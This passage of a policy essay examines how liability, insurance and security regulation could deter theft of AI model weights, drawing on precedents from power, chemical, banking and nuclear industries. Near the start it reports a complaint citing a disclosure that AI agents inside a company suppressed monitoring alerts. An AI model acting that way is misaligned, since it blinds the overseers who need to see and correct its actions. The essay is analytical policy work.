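A similar suit over weight security could ask a court to order better protection before anyone stole a model. The state would not need to trace a particular cyberattack to a particular copy. If a company had exaggerated its security, the state could also allege deception. But the judge would face the same difficulty as in a negligence case, which is deciding how much security to require.

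Ramakrishnan warns that liability also gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose risks, because their findings can become evidence against them. Boone reports, for example, that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. Much of the public evidence about weight security comes from Anthropic's voluntary risk report. A developer that feared being sued might publish less, or avoid looking for signs of an old intrusion. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm.

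### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

A developer can't pay more than it has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell analysed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. If a company owns $20 billion, a $100 billion disaster costs it no more than a $20 billion one. In the smooth example, strict liability would lead to this spending:

| Most the developer can lose | Security spending |
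|---|---|
| $20 billion | $532 million |
| $50 billion | $900 million |
| $100 billion or more | $1,314 million |

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better, because a careful developer can escape liability and save the company. He gives an example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that might cause a $200 billion disaster. It can choose among three safety programmes:

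| Programme | Price | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme, although the comprehensive one is best for society. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to do more, but in this example it helps only a little. A court applying Hand's test would require the comprehensive programme, but the developer would rather accept an expected cost of $60 million than spend $200 million. Under negligence, it would choose the comprehensive programme only if it had at least $30 billion to lose, compared with $37.5 billion under strict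 liability.

Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, concludes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion judgment, that the smaller start-ups probably couldn't, and that OpenAI's ability to pay was uncertain. Those figures date from mid-2025. A company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, could probably raise $20 billion by selling shares, and even $90 billion would be only 6% of its value. The risk that a developer couldn't pay now mainly concerns smaller developers and disasters costing trillions.

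A ruinous lawsuit could even make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan describes a company that expects to go bankrupt if it loses in court. It has little more to lose, so it may take bigger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### Weil's proposal for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large to compensate. He proposes making developers pay for these disasters before they happen. Courts would add punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) when AI caused a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

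Suppose lax security brings a 10% chance each year that thieves will use a stolen old model to do $100 million of damage, and a 0.1% chance that they will use a stolen new one to do $1 trillion. The larger disaster adds $1 billion a year to the expected harm. To make the developer account for that risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages in each of the smaller cases.

Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that companies might prevent the small incidents without doing much about the large risk. The developer in the example could delete its old models and leave the new one as poorly guarded as before. Weil proposes basing the damages heavily on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the large risk, but a jury would find that very hard to estimate.

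American constitutional law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would seldom be acceptable, and in the example they are 100 times that amount. Many near misses also have no victim who could sue. If a developer catches a state halfway through copying its weights, no outsider has been harmed.

In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil writes that liability is a poor tool for funding safety research that every developer could use. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, he also wants compulsory insurance for harms too large for the developer to pay, with requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

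### How insurance could reward security

Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium that even a developer with few assets must pay. The $50 million safeguard in the first example was worth $20 million a year to the developer and $80 million to outsiders. If the developer were liable to those outsiders and insured against their claims, the safeguard would save the developer's insurer $80 million a year. The insurer could pass this saving on as a lower premium, and the developer would gain by buying the safeguard.

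Insurance encourages developers to improve their security only if the insurer can tell how good that security is. If every developer paid the same premium, insurance would make developers less careful. Insurers try to prevent this moral hazard by inspecting customers, requiring safeguards and leaving part of each loss with the customer. They can also refuse to pay if the customer broke the policy's conditions.

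Insurance also needs liability to work, because a developer that isn't liable for outsiders' losses has no reason to insure against them. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) point out that insurance alone probably won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others.

The best evidence for compulsory cover comes from the oil and gas industry. Trout cites economist Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of a Texas rule that made producers carry financial cover for environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small firms that were more likely to have poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply.

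The evidence for cyber insurance is weaker. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second check besides a password) standard, but companies might have adopted it anyway as attacks increased. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers will do much for AI safety, partly because of the record of cyber insurance.

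Trout thinks cyber insurers have priced large attacks fairly well. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. But the drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion for NotPetya under property policies, so much of the loss would not appear in cyber insurance figures. Profits also aren't evidence that customers became more secure, because an insurer can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst attacks.

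### State attacks and the war exclusion

Insurers prefer many small, independent risks. If 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million loss, an insurer expects to pay about $1 billion a year and will rarely pay twice that. If one shared flaw would cause all those losses at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 billion. There are only a few leading AI developers to insure, and a single state might attack them all. A stolen model could also help attackers hit thousands of the insurer's other customers, so one theft might lead to claims on many policies.

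The Merck case shows how war exclusions complicate insurance claims for state-backed cyberattacks. NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to the Russian military, was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world, including to Merck. Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded hostile or warlike action. A New Jersey trial court ruled for Merck, and an appeals court agreed in 2023 that the clause did not apply to a cyberattack on a company far from any military conflict. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

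Insurers have since made their exclusions clearer. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, starting on 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying a company's weights might not do either, so the exclusion might not apply to the theft itself. It might apply to a later attack on a power grid using the stolen model, which is where outsiders would lose most. Cyber policies also commonly exclude the value of stolen trade secrets, which would be much of the developer's own loss.

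Other policies offer little more. Trout thinks developers' existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Several insurers also began excluding AI itself in 2025, and Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo are trying to provide the missing coverage, according to an employee of another AI insurer writing for the Institute for Law & AI. But Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of coverage from commercial insurers.

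### The nuclear model

The nuclear industry faced the same difficulty in the 1950s, when utilities were reluctant to build reactors without insurance and private insurers could not cover a catastrophe. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. The Act combines private insurance with shared funding, channels claims to the reactor's operator, and caps the total payout. The cap was $560 million from 1959 to 1982, according to *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020).

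Today each nuclear reactor site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress decides what to do. Five AI developers would have to contribute about $3 billion each to match the reactor operators' combined contribution. Each would then lose money if a rival's carelessness led to a costly theft, so each would have a reason to press the least secure developer to improve.

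Nuclear insurers seem to judge risk well. They inspect each plant and adjust its premium, and Trout reports that their ratings agree with those of regulators. In 1981 researchers calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Accident records later showed that the insurers' estimate was closer.

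A limit on liability could make operators less careful, but Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays. It proposes compulsory insurance and a liability limit well above what the company could pay by itself. In the smooth example, a developer that can lose at most $20 billion spends $532 million on security without insurance. If it had to insure the first $16 billion of outsiders' losses at an accurate premium, it would spend $621 million. But a developer rich enough to pay for all the losses would cut its spending from $1,314 million to $621 million if its liability stopped at $16 billion. A limit of that size would therefore make a company as valuable as Anthropic less careful.

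Model theft is also easier to hide than a nuclear meltdown, and the resulting harm is harder to trace to its source than radiation from a plant. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an AI incident. After a model is stolen, the insurer and the AI company could disagree about whether the incident was the theft or each later attack, which might come years after the policy ended. Price–Anderson excludes claims arising from an act of war, so copying it would leave unclear whether the insurance covered attacks by states.

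Trout's more recent proposal is a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, that covers only catastrophic risks. It could afford experts in state espionage and fund research that no developer would fund alone. But its inspectors' files would list the weaknesses of every leading developer, which would make them a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

### The terrorism backstop

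Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices. Trout reports that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government shares insurers' losses.

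Under the current terms, which Congress extended in 2019 until the end of 2027, federal payments begin only if an attack causes more than $200 million in insured losses. Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the covered types of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the rest, until insurers and the government have together paid $100 billion in a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $2.2 billion in claims would pay $600 million, and the government would pay $1.6 billion.

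The programme covers violent or dangerous acts meant to intimidate the American public or influence the government, if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism. Quietly copying model weights would not qualify. A later attack on a hospital or power grid might qualify, but only if the attackers had that aim. A state preparing for war or stealing money might not have it.

Extending the programme to stolen models would make insurance easier to buy but could weaken the incentive to invest in security, because the government charges insurers nothing in advance. In the $50 million safeguard example, an insurer responsible for all the outside loss saves $80 million. If the government paid 80% of every claim, the insurer would save only $16 million. Adding the developer's own saving of $20 million brings the total to $36 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. The government could restore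 the incentive by charging a premium that depended on each developer's security. It would then have to inspect the developers itself or trust someone else's inspections, as it would if it regulated their security directly.

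## Security rules for power companies, chemical plants and banks as precedents

Liability makes a developer pay after a theft, but only if someone discovers the theft and proves its consequences. A security rule applies beforehand and doesn't depend on tracing a stolen model, but the regulator has to know what to require. Governments have regulated the security of private companies for decades in industries where a failure would hurt outsiders. The rules for power companies, chemical plants, banks and nuclear plants show what such regulation can achieve. The nuclear rules also divide defence between the operator and the state.

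### Electric utilities

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. Lines in Ohio had sagged into overgrown trees, and the local utility's operators didn't realise how serious the problem was because their alarm software had failed. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, but they recommended replacing the industry's voluntary reliability standards with mandatory ones and tightening its cybersecurity. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, and the first mandatory security standards followed in 2008.

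The power industry largely writes its own security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts them with utilities and other interested parties, who then vote on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves each standard or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to address a problem but can't write the standard itself.

A utility must sort its control systems by how badly their failure would affect the grid. For the more important systems, it has to check employees' backgrounds, look for new security patches at least every 35 days, and cut off a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours. NERC and its regional bodies audit compliance. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine from $1 million per violation per day to more than $1.5 million.

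Actual fines have been much smaller than these maximums allow. In 2018 a utility agreed to pay $2.7 million after a contractor left records of more than 30,000 of its assets open to the internet for 70 days. In 2019 NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 violations by a company that press reports identified as Duke Energy. That was about 0.04% of Duke's annual revenue.

A power company's customers pay for most of its security, because regulators generally set a utility's prices to cover its reasonable costs. Independent generators that sell at market prices have no such guarantee. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also began letting utilities earn a return on some security spending that no standard requires. These rules remove much of a utility's reason to skimp on security, but they can also encourage it to buy expensive equipment when a cheaper measure would work as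 well.

The early standards had a serious loophole, because each utility decided which of its own assets were critical. In a survey that NERC's chief security officer described in 2009, only 29% of companies that owned or operated power plants had identified even one critical asset. NERC later replaced the companies' judgement with fixed criteria, such as a threshold of 1,500 megawatts for a power plant. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, objected that the analysis behind the threshold left out coordinated attacks. Shutting down three 600-megawatt plants would remove more power than shutting down one 1,500-megawatt plant, but all three smaller plants could qualify for the lightest rules.

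Foreign governments have hacked power companies despite the rules. US officials said in 2018 that Russian government hackers had targeted hundreds of companies in energy and other industries, often by breaking into their suppliers first. Officials later said the only control system the hackers had entered belonged to a very small generator. In 2023 the Chinese group Volt Typhoon spent more than 300 days inside the network of a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. NERC's standards cover the high-voltage grid and leave most local distribution to US states, so the Littleton intrusion mainly shows the limits of what the rules cover.

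No publicly known cyberattack has caused a blackout in the United States. That is only weak evidence that the standards work, since a state preparing for war would want to keep its access without using it.

### Chemical plants

The government wrote the security rules for chemical plants to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened. After the attacks of September 2001, officials feared that terrorists would blow up a plant or steal chemicals for a bomb. Congress authorised the Department of Homeland Security to regulate plant security in 2006, and the department issued the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2007.

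Any site that held more than a set amount of one of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The department sorted the high-risk sites into four tiers and required each to write a security plan that met up to 18 performance standards, including one on cybersecurity. Inspectors then visited the site. The law barred the department from rejecting a plan because it lacked a particular measure, so a site could secure its perimeter with a wall, guards or cameras, as long as the overall arrangement worked. Each site paid for its own protection. Fines were initially capped at $25,000 a day, and the department could order a site to close.

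The programme began badly. GAO estimated in 2013 that the department would need another seven to nine years to review about 3,120 plans. That April, a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The depot was not in the programme because it had never reported to the department that it stored many tons of ammonium nitrate.

Reviews later sped up, and by 2023 the programme covered about 3,200 high-risk sites. More than a third of inspections had found at least one security gap, according to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had taken over the programme. More than 3,000 sites had also removed or reduced their dangerous chemicals or changed how they held them. Some of these changes must have reduced the danger, but some chemicals may just have moved to less regulated sites. GAO noted in 2018 that the department's measure of success did not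 show how much less vulnerable the plants had become.

The security rules for chemical plants lapsed on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator, Rand Paul, blocked the bill, and two years later Congress had not revived them. CISA can no longer require security plans or inspect sites without an invitation, and now offers only voluntary help. The chemical industry's main trade groups had wanted the rules renewed. Companies had already paid for most of their defences, and the programme let them check staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they could not do alone. An AI developer worried about foreign agents might value a similar service.

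In January 2024 hackers broke into the online system that plants had used to send CISA their chemical inventories, vulnerability assessments and security plans. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it warned the companies that this was possible. The files of an AI regulator, or of the joint insurer that Trout proposes, would be a similar target.

### Banks

Regulators oversee security at American banks more through inspection than through fixed rules. A 1999 law required financial companies to protect customers' data, and federal agencies set guidelines and send examiners to check that banks follow them. At the largest banks, some examiners work on site full-time. Examiners can privately order a bank to fix a weakness long before anyone considers a fine. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, charges them for its work.

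The OCC fined Capital One $80 million in 2020, after a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans that the bank kept in Amazon's cloud. The regulator said the bank had failed to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud. The fine was about 0.3% of Capital One's annual revenue.

New York State's Department of Financial Services added more specific rules in 2017, after several large breaches. In one of them, in 2014, hackers took the contact details of 76 million households from JPMorgan Chase, which was then spending about $250 million a year on security. They reportedly got in through a server that did not require a second proof of identity. The New York rules require this second proof, along with regular penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in. Companies must also report serious incidents within 72 hours and certify every year that they comply.

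In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to about 22,000 financial companies since January 2025. Legislators were worried that so many companies relied on the same few technology suppliers, and were not responding to any single failure. The most important companies must let testers attack their live systems with real attackers' methods at least every three years. The Act also puts critical suppliers under the direct supervision of EU authorities, who named 19 of them in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A supplier that refuses to cooperate can owe 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months, which adds up to at most about 0.5% of annual turnover. The Act is too new for there to be good evidence of its effect.

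The cost of complying with security rules is hard to separate from what banks would spend on security anyway. A 2020 survey by Deloitte and an industry group found that financial companies spent an average of about 0.5% of revenue on cybersecurity. When a rule raises costs for all competing banks, they can pass much of the increase on to customers.

State attacks have continued under these rules. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iran's government attacked 46 companies and repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. In 2017, Chinese military hackers took the records of nearly 150 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Equifax had a legal duty to protect the data, but no examiner regularly checked whether it did, as examiners do at banks. Hackers later breached the OCC itself, reportedly reading more than 150,000 of its emails over more than a year,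 including material about the condition of the banks it supervises.

### Whether mandates produce paperwork

Critics say security mandates make companies good at passing audits rather than stopping attackers. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reported in 2024 that banks' security chiefs spent 30% to 50% of their time on compliance and dealing with examiners, and that their teams spent up to 70%. The institute wants fewer overlapping rules, so these figures may be too high.

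New York's annual compliance certifications can be false. In 2022 the regulator fined Carnival, a cruise company that also sold insurance, $5 million after four security incidents. Carnival had certified its compliance although it had not fully introduced the required identity checks.

Some statistical evidence also supports the critics. In a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that those that invested in security before a failure had fewer breaches, but that the benefit was smaller when the investment was made under outside pressure. Investment under pressure still helped, though, and for a company that underinvests, the relevant comparison is with having no rule. The European retailer that Moore and colleagues described, whose board would do no more than regulation required, would presumably have done even less without regulation.

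Suppose, in the earlier smooth example, that a regulator makes the developer spend the socially optimal $1,314 million instead of the $347 million it would choose, but 40% of that budget goes on paperwork that stops no attackers. The remaining $788 million still cuts the chance of theft to 2.3%, and the total cost to society falls from $4.8 billion to $3.6 billion. Society would be better off without the rule only if paperwork took more than about 64% of the budget.

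Setting a rule at the wrong level would do more damage. If outsiders would lose only $1 billion from a theft instead of $90 billion, requiring the developer to spend $1,314 million would cost society about $630 million more than leaving the developer alone, even if none of the money went to paperwork.

The records of the three industries suggest that a rule's effect depends heavily on who checks compliance and how. Utilities that were allowed to decide which of their own assets were critical often listed none. Inspectors who walked through chemical plants kept finding security gaps. Testing defences with a realistic attack produces better evidence than reading a company's security policy, although it can't show what a state's best operation would do.

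### How AI developers differ

| | Ability to pass on costs | Speed of technical change | Number of firms | Regulators' knowledge of the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | High for most utilities | Slow; equipment lasts decades | About 1,500 | Good on outages; attack scenarios incomplete |
| Chemicals | Moderate; foreign rivals escape the rules | Slow | About 3,200 high-risk sites | Improved after a poor start |
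| Banks | Fairly high when rivals face the same cost | Fairly fast | Thousands; 22,000 companies in the EU | Strong on fraud and outages, less so on espionage |
| AI developers | Uncertain, but costs are small relative to revenue | Very fast | About six leading American companies | Strong in intelligence agencies, uneven among regulators |

No regulator guarantees AI developers a price that covers their costs. A security rule would raise costs for all American developers, but their customers could switch to foreign or open-weight models. The extra spending is probably manageable. For a developer like Anthropic, spending the extra $967 million from the smooth example in one year would take about 3% of its annualised revenue in early 2026. Developers would find it much harder to make up for slower research by raising prices, because customers won't pay more for a model that has fallen behind.

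A bigger problem with copying NERC's process is that it is slow. In January 2023 FERC ordered a standard for detecting intruders already inside a utility's network. It approved the standard in June 2025 and gave control centres about three more years to comply. The whole process will take nearly six years, while open-weight AI models have been matching the best closed ones within months. GAO found in 2020 that the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants had not been updated in more than ten years. Performance standards like those for chemical plants would go out of date more slowly than a list of required products, as long as someone kept testing whether companies met them.

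The small number of developers should make inspection easier. A regulator could keep a permanent team at each one, as American agencies do at the largest banks, which would have been impossible at 3,200 chemical plants. But letting companies vote on their own rules would work poorly in an industry of six, because any three developers could block a standard that needed a two-thirds majority. Self-regulation does have support. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed with industry an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers.

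The agencies that best understand foreign intelligence services are not normally regulators. King & Spalding describes a Senate bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most advanced models. An agency that understood the attackers could set more useful requirements, but it might not want to tell the companies what it knew, let alone defend its requirements in court.

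### Duties that already apply to developers

AI developers already have some security duties, most of them much weaker than those of a utility or bank:

| Source | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
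| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Act binding, code optional | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Those larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that includes their practices for securing unreleased model weights against theft. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about following it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, the bill does not prescribe "any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

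A developer therefore chooses the standard that the state will hold it to. If its framework promises a safeguard that turns out to cost $50 million, it can buy the safeguard, break the promise and risk a $1 million penalty, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. NERC closed this loophole for utilities when it stopped letting them decide which assets mattered.

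The reporting rule would miss most thefts by a state. A developer must report the theft of its weights within 15 days only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would not have to report it, and people might never connect a later injury to the theft. The law's definition of catastrophic risk has a similar gap. It includes cyberattacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight, but that clause would not cover a foreign officer directing a stolen model to attack a power grid.

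SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the public. An employee who knew that the company had ignored its published practices could tell the state's attorney general, the only official who can seek the penalties. This protection may do more to expose weak security than the reporting rule does.

New York's law copies much of this, including the injury condition, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its main advantage is the regulator. A law firm's summary, DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), says a new office in the Department of Financial Services will enforce the law and have broad power to write further rules. The department has regulated cybersecurity for nearly a decade. Large developers will each pay a proportional share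 of the office's costs, as national banks do for the OCC.

Both state laws may be short-lived. DWT expects them to be prime targets for President Trump's campaign against state AI regulation. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, a draft federal bill would override such laws for three years, while allowing penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, ignoring a requirement for 50 days could cost as much as a $50 million safeguard. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones based on companies' existing practices have become law.

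The EU's AI Act demands more, requiring adequate cybersecurity for the riskiest general-purpose models. A developer can follow the code of practice or show in another way that it complies. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the code, a developer must define a security goal that names the kinds of attackers its defences are meant to stop, as the Future of Life Institute's extract shows. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and other attackers the developer expects. A company that has publicly warned about foreign spies would find it awkward to leave them out, but the code does not set a minimum of SL4 or SL5.

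The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires a developer to explain to the EU's AI Office how its defences meet the security goal. The explanation must cover how closely the defences match guidance such as RAND's study, and include any available reports from outside security reviewers. The Office normally receives it unredacted by the time the model goes on the market, so it could compare developers in a way the public can't. But a state might steal the model months before release, when the Office may have no information about it. Developers can also refuse to sign the code, as Meta did.

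Six companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They later agreed to dates, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 they are to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

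These audits may have little to do with weight theft. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord's controls monitor what models can do and try to stop them from hacking other systems. A developer could pass such an audit even if a foreign intelligence service could easily steal its weights. The administration announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, but developers can't see inside one another's networks. The accord could still help if the audits also covered security. The director of national intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the dates, so the task force is better placed than most regulators to ask for that.

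### Anthropic's proposal for federal duties

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes stronger duties than American law now contains. They would apply to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each developer would have to maintain a security programme covering its model weights, computing infrastructure, partners' access and internal processes. The programme would have to be "robust to external and insider threats" and grow stronger as the consequences of a theft increased.

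A government agency could demand detailed documentation. Developers would also have to run regular penetration tests, including tests of their defences against insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. Outside evaluators with privileged access to a model would need security that matched the damage a thief could do with the model. This would partly address the risk that attackers could steal the weights more easily through auditors.

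Developers would have to report any unauthorised copying of their weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if it had hurt no one. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill, similarly counts weight theft as a critical safety incident without requiring an injury. The reporting rule would cost developers little and would give the government its first reliable list of detected thefts.

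Enforcement is the weak part of Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic wants civil penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would avoid the trivial fines of SB 53. But the violations it lists for these penalties are skipping a required evaluation, failing to publish a safety framework and failing to report an incident, and the list does not include poor security. The proposal also does not specify a security level or which attackers the programme must stop, so an agency would have to decide what "robust" means, and a developer at SL3 could argue that it already qualifies.

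Anthropic may benefit from these duties because it already publishes risk reports and tests its defences, so complying might cost its rivals more. But a company that fears falling behind if it acts alone also has an honest reason to want a rule that binds everyone. Anthropic told Congress not to override state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026), and its framework says that complying with federal rules should not protect a developer from being sued under state law. Those positions expose Anthropic itself to more regulation and lawsuits.

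## Whether defence against foreign states is the developer's job or the government's

Supporters of liability and security rules assume that developers could protect their models better if they had more reason to. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues instead that defending companies against foreign states is the government's job, and that the government has not done it. It says private companies lack the government's "unique tools, authorities, and resources".

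If a developer spends too little on security because outsiders bear most of the loss from an attack, making it pay for their losses would close the gap. But no fine will help if the developer lacks something that only a government can supply. Even a company facing a $100 billion bill has no legal power to tap a foreign intelligence officer's phone or expel that officer from the country.

### Which protections are public goods

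In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that the supplier can't withhold it from people who don't pay. Society should keep buying it until the cost of the last unit equals that unit's total value to everyone. A single buyer stops much earlier because it counts only its own benefit.

Deterrence comes closest to being a public good. If the United States credibly threatens sanctions against any state that steals model weights, the threat protects each additional developer at no extra cost. Counter-espionage is similar, since breaking up a spy network protects every company the network might have targeted. But it is partly rival, because officers who are watching one company can't watch another.

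Threat intelligence is non-rival but excludable. Sharing a warning about a new attack method with more developers doesn't make it less useful to each of them, but a government agency can choose who receives it. The agency may have good reason to be selective, since each additional recipient makes it more likely that the attackers will learn of the warning and change their methods.

Access controls, staff vetting and building design are mostly private goods from the companies' point of view, because one developer's measures don't protect another's weights. They do make everyone whom a stolen model could harm a little safer, and that safety is a public good. Clean air is also a public good, and factories install the filters that protect it. The public's interest in security is a reason to require developers to take these measures, or to help pay for them, but it doesn't mean that the government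 should run their facilities.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) proposed dividing such duties by placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In later work, he and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of preventing it, and to act on the answer. This test suits the theft of model weights better, because preventing it takes information and legal powers as well as money.

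| Protection | Public good? | Who can provide it most cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Yes, nearly | Government |
| Counter-espionage | Mostly | Government, with tips from developers |
| Threat intelligence | Non-rival but excludable | Government, with attack data from developers |
| Access controls | No | Developer |
| Staff vetting | No | Developer for behaviour at work, government for foreign ties |
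| Building design | No | Developer, with government advice on spying techniques |

Vetting shows why the test has to be applied to each task separately. Only the developer can easily notice that an employee has started copying unusual files, but if the employee's cousin works for a foreign spy service, an intelligence agency is likely to be the only one that knows. Some tasks also depend on others. A warning that a state is using a particular stolen password is useful only if the developer keeps sign-in records and can search them.

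### Where American nuclear rules draw the line

American nuclear regulators have divided this work between companies and the state since the 1960s. In 1967 Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, objected to two reactors planned about 25 miles south of the city because Cuba might bomb them. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to consider the danger and put its policy into a regulation, 10 CFR 50.13. The regulation excuses plant owners from taking measures specifically against attacks by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person" (FindLaw, *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*).

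The Atomic Energy Commission had three main reasons for not requiring reactor owners to defend against foreign enemies. A private company can't predict what weapons an enemy will use over a reactor's lifetime, the military traditionally defends against such attacks and all citizens pay for it, and much of the relevant information is secret. The D.C. Circuit upheld the policy in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968). The court thought Congress expected an owner to prove that a plant was secure against the owner's "own treachery, negligence, or incapacity", but not against whatever a foreign enemy might have by 1984.

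Plant owners must still defend against a defined attack, called the design basis threat. *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* (eCFR, version in force in July 2026) describes attackers with military training who are willing to die. They may attack in several groups, have help from an insider, and use automatic weapons, explosives, and vehicle bombs on land or water. The threat also includes a cyber attack. Secret guidance gives the details, such as specific weapons.

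The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which now licenses reactors, explained how the two rules fit together in *Design Basis Threat* (2007). The defined threat depends on what attackers can do, not on their identity, sponsor or nationality. It is limited to the largest force that private guards can reasonably be expected to face, partly because the law reserves the most powerful weapons for the military and police. The commission still expects guards to resist a stronger force as well as they can.

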